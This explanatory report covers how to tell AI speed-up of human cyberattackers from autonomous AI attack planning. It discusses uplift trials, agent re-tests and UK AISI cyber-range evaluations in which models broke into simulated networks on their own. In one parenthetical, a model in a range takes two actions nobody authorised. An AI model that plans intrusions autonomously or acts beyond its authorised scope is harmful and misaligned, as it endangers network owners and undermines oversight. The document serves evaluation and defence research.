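# Telling AI speed-up of human attackers from independent planning by AI in cyberattacks

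## What the two claims mean

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into computer systems to steal from them or damage them. Attackers now use AI models, chiefly large language models, which produce text and computer code on request. A model can make a human attacker faster or more skilled, or it can do the planning itself by choosing the victim, deciding what to try first and dropping what fails. People call both uses "autonomous". Telling them apart became a public issue with GTG-1002, an espionage campaign whose operators used Anthropic's model Claude.

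The distinction matters to defenders in practice. When AI speeds up human attackers, defenders face more of the attacks they already know, but attackers are still limited by the need for a person to plan each one. That limit weakens if the AI does the planning.

### Intrusions, agents and scaffolds

Most intrusions follow the same few stages. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, finding out what machines the target runs, who works there and which software is out of date. The attacker then gains first access, for example through a stolen password or a flaw in a program exposed to the internet. The first machine is rarely the one the attacker wants, so the attacker moves on to others inside the network, gathering passwords and permissions. Finally, the attacker copies data out or does damage.

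*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) divides the same sequence into seven stages, following a scheme by the defence company Lockheed Martin. It draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks and gives examples from the first stage to the last, including reading up on a published software flaw, adding encryption to existing malicious code, and finding the sensitive documents in a large store. Most of these read like tasks that a person had already defined before using the model.

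In this report, an agent is a model that acts through tools in a loop, reading each result before it chooses its next action. A chatbot that answers one question and waits is not an agent in this sense. The word has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*. They quote OpenAI, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, whose definition requires the model to direct its own process and use of tools. A fixed script that includes a language model could meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's.

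A scaffold is ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and may also contain rules for moving between stages. People write scaffolds and can build a good deal of planning into them. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on hacking exercises, they gave the model a goal, a description of the environment and a tool for running commands, and allowed it thirty commands per attempt. The model may have made other decisions in those tests, but it did not choose its goal and could not continue past the thirtieth command.

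### Uplift

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would achieve without it. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two forms. Capability uplift improves attackers' skills, so that more people can mount sophisticated attacks, while throughput uplift raises the scale and speed of attacks. More precisely, capability uplift concerns what a human attacker can do at all, however slowly, and throughput uplift concerns how many attacks, or how much attack work, they complete in a given time.

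If someone completes two intrusions a month unaided and ten with AI, the throughput uplift is 10 ÷ 2, a factor of five. Capability uplift is when AI enables someone to complete an intrusion who could never have completed one alone, however long they tried. It can't be expressed as a ratio, because that would mean dividing by an unaided rate of zero. The distinction blurs in practice. A job that would take a person eight years alone is impossible for most purposes, so a tool that shortens it to a month arguably provides both kinds of uplift.

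The measured speed-up depends on what "without AI" means. Attackers had scanners and scripts long before language models, so a comparison with attackers who have no tools would credit AI with the work of older tools. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for models with dangerous capabilities, uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, which still includes the older tools.

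Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how long a task takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the user still needs, and how well the work repeats across many targets. Time and repetition mostly reflect throughput, expertise mostly reflects capability, and success rate can reflect either. None of these measures shows whether the human or the AI made the decisions. The same paper names autonomous systems as a separate source of risk, but its examples include "automated reconnaissance", which need not involve autonomy.

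### Automation and autonomy

Automation means carrying out steps without a human at the keyboard, whether or not the system makes any decisions along the way. Autonomy is the degree to which the system, rather than a person or a fixed program, decides what to do next. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), a roboticist at the security company Alias Robotics, argues in *Cybersecurity AI* that his industry constantly confuses the two. His example of automation is a factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times. He describes an autonomous system as one that adapts its actions to reach a goal in situations its designers never explicitly programmed. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) similarly distinguishes autonomy from automation by independent decision-making in unpredictable environments.

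Mayoral-Vilches then sorts security tools into six levels, which he adapts from the car industry's levels of driving automation.

| Level | Name | What the system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Manual tools | Runs the commands it receives | Make every decision |
| 2 | Assisted by a language model | Suggests strategies and writes code | Supervise and carry out every action |
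| 3 | Semi-automated | Runs whole attack sequences in well-defined scenarios | Handle odd cases, check findings, choose remedies |
| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | Plans, scans, exploits and suggests fixes | Oversee, and supply strategy in complex cases |
| 5 | Autonomous | Everything, in all conditions | Nothing |

Mayoral-Vilches put the best systems of 2025 at Levels 3 to 4 and called Level 5 aspirational. His example of a system approaching Level 4 is CAI, which his own company makes. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) repeats the scale and maps it onto AI as a tool (Levels 0 to 2), as a partner (2 to 4) and as an agent (4 to 5). It has the same lead author, so it adds no independent support for the scale.

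The scale separates a scanner from an agent well, but it is less good at showing whether the human or the AI does the planning. The AI already helps with planning at Level 2, before the system scans or attacks anything, and Level 3 differs mainly in who carries out the plan. A tool can therefore move up a level by running the commands itself, without doing any more of the planning.

Level numbers also mean different things to different authors. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) puts 39 of 47 offensive systems at "Level 3", but it defines that level differently from Mayoral-Vilches. In the survey, the systems below Level 3 are the ones that keep some form of human approval, while a Level 3 system on Mayoral-Vilches's scale still needs people to step in.

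### The five planning decisions

A level is too coarse, then, and it helps to look at decisions one at a time. Tactical execution means carrying out a step whose purpose somebody has already fixed, such as scanning a named network. Strategic planning means making five decisions and revising them as evidence comes in. A woman tracing her family's history has to make all five:

- **The aim.** She wants the year in which her great-grandmother emigrated, and not the whole family tree.
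- **The target.** She picks the port archive in Hamburg over the one in Bremen.
- **The order of stages.** She reads the parish registers first, because a birth year will narrow down the passenger lists.
- **When to change course.** The surname turns up nowhere, so she searches by home village.
- **When to stop.** Two independent records agree on 1904, and she closes the file.

If a researcher hires twenty helpers and gives each one a register to search and a surname to look for, the search goes much faster, but none of the helpers has planned anything.

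The aim of an attack might be espionage or extortion, and the target might be a particular company. A model can make some of these decisions and not others. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, under the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems with no human intervention, or it can devise and execute new attack strategies from start to finish "given only a high level desired goal". In the second case, a person still supplies the aim, and the model has to work out how to achieve it. The level below, "High", includes models that "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions, according to a separate OpenAI post, and a model can assist without doing any planning. These definitions may change,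 since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### Two questions, four kinds of operation

Establishing uplift requires comparing an outcome with AI to the outcome without it, while establishing autonomy requires finding out who made a decision. An operation can therefore rate high on both, on only one or on neither.

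| | People or fixed programs plan | The model plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Much better outcome than without AI** | Human attacker with a powerful helper | Independent and effective attack |
| **Much the same outcome as without AI** | Minor convenience | Independent but ineffective attack |

A *human attacker with a powerful helper* chooses the victims and the route, and has the model write code and sift stolen files for ten victims at once. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AI mostly gave attackers speed and scale rather than breakthrough capabilities. That fits this cell, though newer models have long since overtaken the one they tested.

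In an independent and effective attack, a person sets a goal and takes no further part. The model finds a target, decides the order of the stages, changes its approach when something fails, and completes a job that the person could not have done alone or could have done only much more slowly.

*Minor convenience.* An attacker asks a chatbot to explain an error message that a search engine would have explained as well.

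An AI can attack independently but ineffectively. For example, an agent in a cyber range (a simulated network where attacks can do no harm) might be given only a goal, choose its own plan, revise it four times and still fail. It has shown a great deal of autonomy but provided no uplift. Such cases are easy to overlook because a failed attack leaves little damage to report.

Both scales are matters of degree, and the table splits each into two levels for convenience. High scores on the two scales are likely to go together, because a person who no longer has to plan each attack can run more of them. But a person with a long list of targets and a good script can also run more attacks, so a rise in volume is weak evidence that AI is doing the planning.

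Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* shows how easily the two claims can be confused. Its first version, published in May 2024, had two cyber thresholds. "Cyber enablement" meant enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, which is capability uplift. "Cyber autonomy" meant fully automating opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations. Google's stated concern was that automation would cut the cost of such attacks and allow them at scale, which is a concern about throughput, even though the threshold was named for autonomy. By April 2026 Google had only one cyber threshold, "cyber uplift". This is a sensible thing for a company trying to limit harm to track, because victims suffer from outcomes, but a model that crosses the threshold may or may not be doing the planning.

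### When a decision is the model's own

To call a decision the model's own, three things must hold:

1. The decision was not in the human's instructions.
2. The scaffold did not fix it.
3. It would have differed had the findings differed.

An agent testing a simulated office network might try the mail server, find no weakness, and turn to the file server. If the operator had written "then try the file server", the operator decided on the switch. If the scaffold has a list of machines and moves down it after each failure, whoever wrote the list decided. And if the agent would have gone to the file server even with the mail server unprotected, it was following a fixed sequence regardless of what it found.

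Mayoral-Vilches gives a real case in which the instructions and the scaffold matter. XBOW, an AI system for security testing, reached the top of a leaderboard for finding software flaws, and its makers called it fully autonomous. He objects that people reviewed its reports before submission, wrote its prompts, built its attack tools and guided its decision logic. The review is the weaker objection here because it came after the system had found the flaws. The prompts and decision logic matter more because they could contain a plan that people made.

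The requirement about findings resembles a more formal definition in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse choosing between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the other one. Going right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the cheese is instead on the right with probability 0.1, the two numbers swap. A mouse that learns of this change and goes left is pursuing the cheese. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not adjust if the pipe got wider.

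Their other example, the thermostat, shows why sensitivity to findings is not enough. A thermostat responds to what it measures, as does any script with an "if" in it. But if someone swaps the heater for a cooler, the thermostat carries on as before and makes a cold room colder. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. In an attack, the people who wrote the scaffold have the same role as the thermostat's designers. A branch they wrote in advance is their decision, even when the software takes it unattended.

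Training complicates this because a language model has learned from many accounts of attacks and may reproduce the usual order of stages, which neither the operator nor the scaffold supplied. If it keeps to that order whatever it finds, the decision fails the third condition and does not count as the model's own. If it has learned a playbook with branches and follows the branch that fits what it finds, the decision does count as the model's own, even though it may not be original. "Own" refers to where the decision came from and implies nothing about wishes or motives.

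The third condition is also the hardest to check, because it concerns what the agent would have done if its findings had been different. In a test, researchers can change the findings and rerun the agent many times to see whether its choice shifts. They need many runs because language models usually have some randomness in their output and can choose differently on identical evidence. After a real attack, nobody can rerun the victim's network, so investigators have to infer the answer from whatever records survive.

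At an approval point, a human must agree before the operation continues. Mayoral-Vilches holds that any chance of a human veto makes people a working part of the decision, and so disqualifies a system from Level 5. That is fair as a description of a whole operation, but it is misleading about single decisions. If the model drafts a plan and a person clicks "yes", the person has decided that the operation should continue, and the plan can still meet all three conditions. If the person instead strikes out half the plan and sends back the rest with comments, those comments become part of the instructions, and what follows from them is partly the person's work.

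## Measuring speed-up with human trials

Uplift is easier to test than independent planning because researchers can count its outcomes. They still need to know what the same attacker would have done without AI, but one person can't attempt the same attack for the first time both with and without it. Comparing AI users with whoever is available can mislead. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), for instance, compares the contestants in a hacking competition with one newcomer, who used the CAI agent and solved four of five challenges. The newcomer was also a systems engineer and one of the researchers, so that background may explain the result as much as the agent does.

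### How a randomised trial works

In a randomised trial, researchers record each participant's existing skill, then randomly assign each one to a group with AI or a control group without it. If the groups are large enough, they should be similar in skill, patience and everything else that affects the result. A difference between the groups' results that is too large to be explained by chance is then probably due to the AI.

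All participants attempt the same tasks under the same time limit. In cybersecurity these are usually capture-the-flag challenges, in which the participant breaks into a deliberately weak system and finds a hidden piece of text (the flag) that proves the break-in. An attack chain is a series of steps that leads from first access to a final goal. The researchers record who finishes and how long they take.

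The trial gives two estimates, the difference in completion rates and the ratio of completion times. Suppose 14 of 40 novices finish with AI and 8 of 40 finish without it. The completion rates are 35% and 20%, a difference of 15 percentage points. If those who finished took 3 hours on average with AI and 4.5 hours without it, finishers with AI were 1.5 times as fast (4.5 ÷ 3).

Because of the time limit, a higher completion rate does not necessarily mean capability uplift. A person who fails in eight hours might have succeeded in twenty, so an AI that only made people faster would also raise the completion rate.

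With groups this small, luck can affect the result a lot. Researchers express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95% of repeated trials. For the 15-point difference above, the interval runs from about −4 to 34 points. Because it includes zero, the result is not statistically significant. The AI may have made no difference, but it may also have raised completion by 30 points, so a non-significant result does not show that the AI had no effect.

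*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a biology trial, is a good model of reporting. The researchers registered their plan before the trial so that they could not pick a flattering outcome afterward, and they blinded the investigators to which participants had AI. Among 153 novices attempting laboratory work in virology, 5.2% of those with AI completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in four.

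Participants themselves always know whether they have AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running trials of this kind, and several of the problems they describe push the estimate in a predictable direction:

- People who know they have AI may try harder or expect to succeed, which can inflate the measured uplift.
- People in the control group may secretly use AI, or find it built into their ordinary tools, which shrinks it.
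- Beginners who have never used a chatbot may gain little until they have had months of practice, which also shrinks it.

Other problems could bias the measured speed-up in either direction. Real attackers do not volunteer for trials, so researchers recruit students or professionals with different motives. The model can also change during a trial. One interviewee, who was preparing a cybersecurity trial, noticed that "the same exact model" had begun to refuse many more requests.

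### RAND's trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges formed three attack chains of different levels of difficulty.

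Half the participants had access to AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots and had eight hours, according to a later RAND report.

Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, so the chatbots of 2025 did not enable such people to complete a difficult attack. Completion rates are much weaker evidence about whether AI helped them get further, because someone who gets halfway with AI instead of a tenth of the way without it still counts as a failure.

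On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Aguirre and colleagues call the completion estimates "generally" insignificant across skill levels, and the speed differences were not significant either.

RAND's summary of the trial gives no confidence intervals, and readers cannot calculate them because it also omits the number of novices and the completion rates behind the 18-point gain. A gain of that size could be statistically significant or not, depending on how many novices finish unaided. Suppose, for illustration, that each group had 39 novices, so that 18 points meant seven extra finishers. If 12 finished unaided and 19 finished with AI, the interval would run from about −3 to 39 points and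 include zero. If 1 finished unaided and 8 finished with AI, it would run from about 4 to 32 points and exclude zero.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in the attack chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would show up across all the tasks. They suggest AI gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Some of that motivation could have come from just knowing that help was available.

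The order of the questions could produce part of the same pattern. If participants must answer each question to reach the next, everyone attempts the first but only some reach the fifth. If AI helps weaker novices get past the early questions, the AI group will contain more of them by the fifth question than the control group does. AI would then seem to help less on the fifth question even if it helped each person just as much as on the first. Researchers can avoid this by comparing how far everyone in each group got, including those who dropped out early.

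Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a query, and 40% of those, roughly 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with working safeguards. Attackers who know how to get around refusals, or who use a model without safeguards, might gain more.

The researchers had set the goal and the systems to attack, and by dividing the chains into questions they had probably set much of the order too. The participant or the chatbot still had to decide what to try and when to give up on it. A novice who pasted in every command the chatbot suggested could have recorded the same time as a technical participant who chose the approach and asked only for the exact wording of a command.

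Participants' conversations with the AI would help to tell speed-up from independent planning. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes an in-person contest where researchers gave players an AI assistant and analysed 2,299 chat messages, partly to see whether the human or the AI drove the next step and how that changed over time. A randomised trial that analysed such logs could measure both speed-up and AI planning in the same participants.

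### Times measured only among finishers

Both of RAND's speed figures cover only people who completed a challenge. That is natural, since the others have no completion time, but it can badly distort the comparison. Suppose that each group has 20 people, alike in every respect, and an eight-hour limit:

| | Finishers | Average time among finishers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 people at 2 hours each | 2 hours |
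| With AI | 10 people at 1 hour each, and 10 more at 4 hours each | 2.5 hours |

The average finishing time with AI is (10 × 1 + 10 × 4) ÷ 20 = 2.5 hours, a quarter longer than without AI, even though everyone who could finish unaided became twice as fast. The average rises only because the AI group's finishers include ten slower people who would have failed without AI.

Random assignment doesn't prevent this. It makes the groups alike at the start, but AI affects who finishes, so the finishers in the two groups may not be alike. Researchers can't restrict the comparison to people who would have finished without AI, because in a real trial they can't identify those ten people in the AI group.

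They can instead include everyone by counting each person who never finished as having used the full eight hours. The average without AI is then (10 × 2 + 10 × 8) ÷ 20 = 5 hours. With AI it is still 2.5 hours, so the AI group is twice as fast. This figure depends on the time limit, so a fuller report would also give the share of each group that had finished after one hour, two hours and so on.

The training company Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that about 73% of the 120 teams using AI agents completed at least one challenge, against 46% of the 958 human-only teams. Among the teams that solved anything, those with AI were slightly slower on average. One possible reason is that AI enabled weaker teams to solve challenges, but slowly. Teams chose whether to use AI rather than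 being assigned at random, so those that chose it may have differed in skill or effort from the start.

The speed-up ratio of 2.2 in RAND's trial could be too low or too high. If AI helped slower novices finish when they otherwise wouldn't have, the true speed-up for novices was larger. If AI instead misled some slow but capable people until they gave up, only the quick ones would remain, and 2.2 would be too high. With few finishers, one or two unusually slow people in the control group could also change the ratio substantially.

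Even an accurate ratio for one task overstates the speed-up of a whole operation if AI helps with only part of it. Suppose the kind of work tested in the trial takes up half of an attacker's time, and AI makes it 2.2 times faster while the rest stays the same. The operation then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 2.2 = 0.73 of its original time, so it is only about 1.4 times faster. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing measurement on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could lead fairly quickly to more successful attacks.

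### Whether AI helps weaker attackers most

If AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones, the gap between them shrinks. Researchers call this skill-levelling. Aguirre and colleagues say the larger estimates for novices may be a sign of it, though they call the evidence limited.

The claim is weaker than the figures 18 and 5 make it look, because it rests on the 13-point difference between them, which carries the uncertainty of both. With 39 people in every group and middling completion rates, the margin of error on that difference would be about 30 points either way. There may also be a ceiling effect. If 90% of technical participants finished the easiest chain without AI, it could raise their completion rate by at most 10 points, however much it helped them.

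*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found a clearer effect by counting completed steps, which picks up progress that a count of completed attacks would miss. "Script kiddie" is slang for a low-skilled attacker who relies on programs that other people wrote. In the experiment, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, either with code that a model had written or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.71.

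A second analysis of the same experiment compared the groups task by task and was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it. A 50% chance would mean no difference.

On skill-levelling, Che and colleagues report that participants below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of their gap to the top performers. Some of this could be regression to the mean. People who do badly in one session often do better in the next without help, so if participants were ranked by their unaided attempts, the weakest would appear to catch up even if the code were useless. A third group that made both attempts unaided would show how much catching up to expect from chance.

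At NeuroGrid, the solve rate of AI teams was 3.2 times that of human-only teams across all participants, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. According to SecurityBrief UK, AI teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same period overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. AI may therefore narrow the skill gap in what people can solve but widen it in how quickly they work, though here too the teams chose their own groups.

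Strong skill-levelling would mean that the model supplies something novices lack. That could be planning, or equally it could be working code or the correct form of a command. In the experiment by Che and colleagues, for example, participants received code for steps that experts had already laid out. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could give one group of novices an expert's plan, a second group AI, and a third group both. If the third group did no better than the first, AI's main contribution was probably planning.

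### The re-test with Claude Code

By the time RAND published its trial, newer models had replaced those it tested. Repeating a human trial means recruiting new people, whereas an AI agent can attempt the old challenges within a day. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets Claude run commands and write files on a computer. They used the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The AI solved each challenge in under an hour, and the fees for all of them totalled less than 20 US dollars.

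The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. People stepped in only to work around programs that had stopped responding. Almost nobody had finished the harder chains, so there are hardly any human times to compare with the agent's.

This striking improvement may not be due only to the AI working independently, because three things had changed since the trial. The models were newer, they could run commands themselves instead of only giving advice, and the human had gone from doing the work to watching for hung processes. To separate these effects, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, as in the table below, where each row differs from the one above it in a single respect.

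| Set-up | Model | Interface | What the human does | Has RAND reported it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2025 models | Chatbot | Chooses each step and carries it out | Yes, Aguirre and colleagues |
| B | Claude 4.6 | Chatbot | Chooses each step and carries it out | No |
| C | Claude 4.6 | Agent that runs commands | Chooses each step | No |
| D | Claude 4.6 | Agent that runs commands | Works around hung processes | Yes, Sperisen and colleagues |

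If novices did nearly as well in B as the agent did in D, the better model would explain most of the improvement. If most of the improvement came between B and C, the agent's ability to run commands would explain it, because people would no longer have to copy commands by hand or risk mistyping them. Only an improvement from C to D would show that leaving the decisions to the model helped. C could even beat D if the human were an expert, since an expert might make better decisions than the model.

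The newer models probably account for part of it. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the same simulated networks, and each generation did better than the one before. All seven models ran as agents, so a change of interface cannot explain the improvement.

The re-test is fairly good evidence that the agent did some planning of its own. Prompts without hacking knowledge could hardly have contained the intermediate steps, and Claude Code is a general programming tool rather than a scaffold built around an attack plan. So the agent probably chose much of the order of stages and decided when to change course. The remaining condition for calling a decision the model's own is that it would have been different if the agent had found something else, and Sperisen and colleagues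 do not report whether this was true.

People still made a real contribution by supplying the aim and the target. In the security company Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents that had to search a whole domain without a specific target solved fewer challenges and spent 2 to 2.5 times as much on each success.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. They infer this from the simplicity of the prompts and describe no new trial with novices. The inference is plausible, because Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that a low-skilled attacker breached at least 14 companies by giving Claude vague instructions. But nobody was defending the vulnerable systems in the challenges, so success there does not establish how a novice would fare against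 defenders who notice and respond.

During the re-test, one model used progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which saved it time and money. The time and cost of that run therefore cannot be used to measure an attack from scratch. To get comparable figures, researchers need to restore the system to its original state before each run.

The behaviour also hints at adaptation, because the agent used something it found along the way, but an agent that routinely searches every machine it enters might do the same without revising any plan. Running the agent several times on a clean system and several times on one that has already been partly broken into would show whether it drops stages it no longer needs. Sperisen and colleagues warn that if a company repairs only part of the damage from one intrusion, a later agent may build on what is left, which would make it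 harder for investigators to work out who did what.

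## Testing models that work alone

In RAND's re-test, an agent apparently worked out for itself how to solve short challenges against systems that people had chosen. An intrusion into a company's network takes longer and involves many machines, so an agent working alone has more to plan and more chances to go wrong. Researchers test this in cyber ranges. These tests cannot measure uplift, because they don't compare human attackers with and without AI. But they rule out one important explanation for an agent's success, which is that a person was steering it during the attack.

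### How a cyber range works

An agent in one of AISI's simulated networks receives a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it alone over many steps. The instructions state the goal and mark out what the agent may attack. In one set of runs that OpenAI has described, AISI's prompt identified the networks in scope, named several systems as out of scope and told the agent to retrieve a flag. AISI also gave the agent internet access and switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the underlying ability. (The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still took two actions that nobody had authorised.)

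The agent also needs tools and a budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the setup for an AISI range called The Last Ones. The scaffold was a standard agent loop with ordinary security-testing software. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold condensed earlier text during each run.

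Evaluators score each run on whether the agent reached the final goal and on how far it got through the attack. The Last Ones has 32 steps in nine milestones, so an agent that fails near the end scores higher than one that fails near the start.

The two scores can differ widely because small failure rates add up over a long attack. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.95 and any mistake ends the run. It would complete all 32 steps with probability 0.95³² ≈ 0.19. At 0.99 per step, that probability would be 0.72. In practice, the agent can try again after a mistake until its budget runs out, so finishing depends a lot on noticing that something has failed and looking for another way. Knowing when to change course is one of the five planning decisions.

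### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a slightly higher figure for GPT-5.5 and added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The table also includes Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system.

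| Model | The Last Ones, full completions | Cooling Tower, full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With only ten attempts, luck can greatly affect the results. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate is about 7% to 65% for 3 completions in 10 attempts, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. Based on The Last Ones alone, the newer version of Mythos Preview may be no better than the first. Its success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, makes a real improvement more likely.

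Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview therefore completed about 220 steps over ten attempts, of which its three full completions account for 96. Its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, a little over halfway.

This is fairly good evidence that the models chose the order of stages themselves, since nobody intervened and a simple loop with tools contains no plan of attack. But AISI had laid a route through the network for the agent to find, which makes planning easier. Breaking into a protected system is more likely to help the agent in such a test than on a real network, where most protected systems hold nothing useful to an attacker.

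### A network with no planted route

Since April 2026, AISI has built a series of harder ranges, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for office work, administration and research. AISI gave the agents only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research section, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

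AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An infrastructure fault cut one other GPT-6 Astra run short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate has a lower end of about 74%.

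The "five hours" in the headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI did not measure how much either model could help a human attacker, so these figures are not an estimate of uplift.

This is stronger evidence of planning than a completed run of The Last Ones. AISI had not planned a route, so its instructions and scaffold could hardly have revealed one. AISI also reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. An agent that tests a hypothesis and acts on the result is using its findings to choose its next step, which is the hardest of the three conditions to establish. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges.

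A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting point without first breaking into the outer machines. This complicates the result because the models skipped a stage that AISI had meant to test. AISI plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately. The mistake doesn't count against planning, though, because AISI had not intended that way in, so the models were not following a prepared route.

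### The view at the start of 2026

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, concluded that AI systems could not yet carry out long attack sequences reliably without human help. Irregular had reached much the same view toward the end of 2025. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* described models that wrote correct commands and proposed sensible next steps. In longer operations, however, they drifted into unrelated tasks, lost track of what they had found out about the network, and failed to find another approach when one was blocked. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* adds that models often failed to fix errors they had caused.

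The first results on The Last Ones did not overturn this finding, because an agent that fails seven times in ten is not reliable. But the two Astra models succeeded in all 23 of their finished runs, so for simulated networks like Zero Energy, the finding is out of date less than a year after publication. It may still hold for networks with defenders who notice an attack and respond, because neither range had any.

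### Passive targets and a given goal

The Last Ones has no defenders and little defensive software, and an agent is not penalised for setting off an alarm. This makes the attack easier and removes a large part of the planning, because the agent does not have to decide whether an action is worth the risk of detection. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well an agent can judge that risk.

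Zero Energy partly fixes this. It has software that watches each machine for malicious activity, but no security team to act on a warning. AISI also had to switch off one of Windows's built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation. The network is small, with no cloud services or real users. It also lacks the forgotten old systems that give attackers openings in many companies, which may make it harder to attack than a real network in that respect.

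Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped to review the range's security design, cautions that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies' networks on their own, as Help Net Security reports. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI reasons that the models' new behaviour suggests abilities beyond those it measured. Better scaffolds or larger budgets could also raise the scores.

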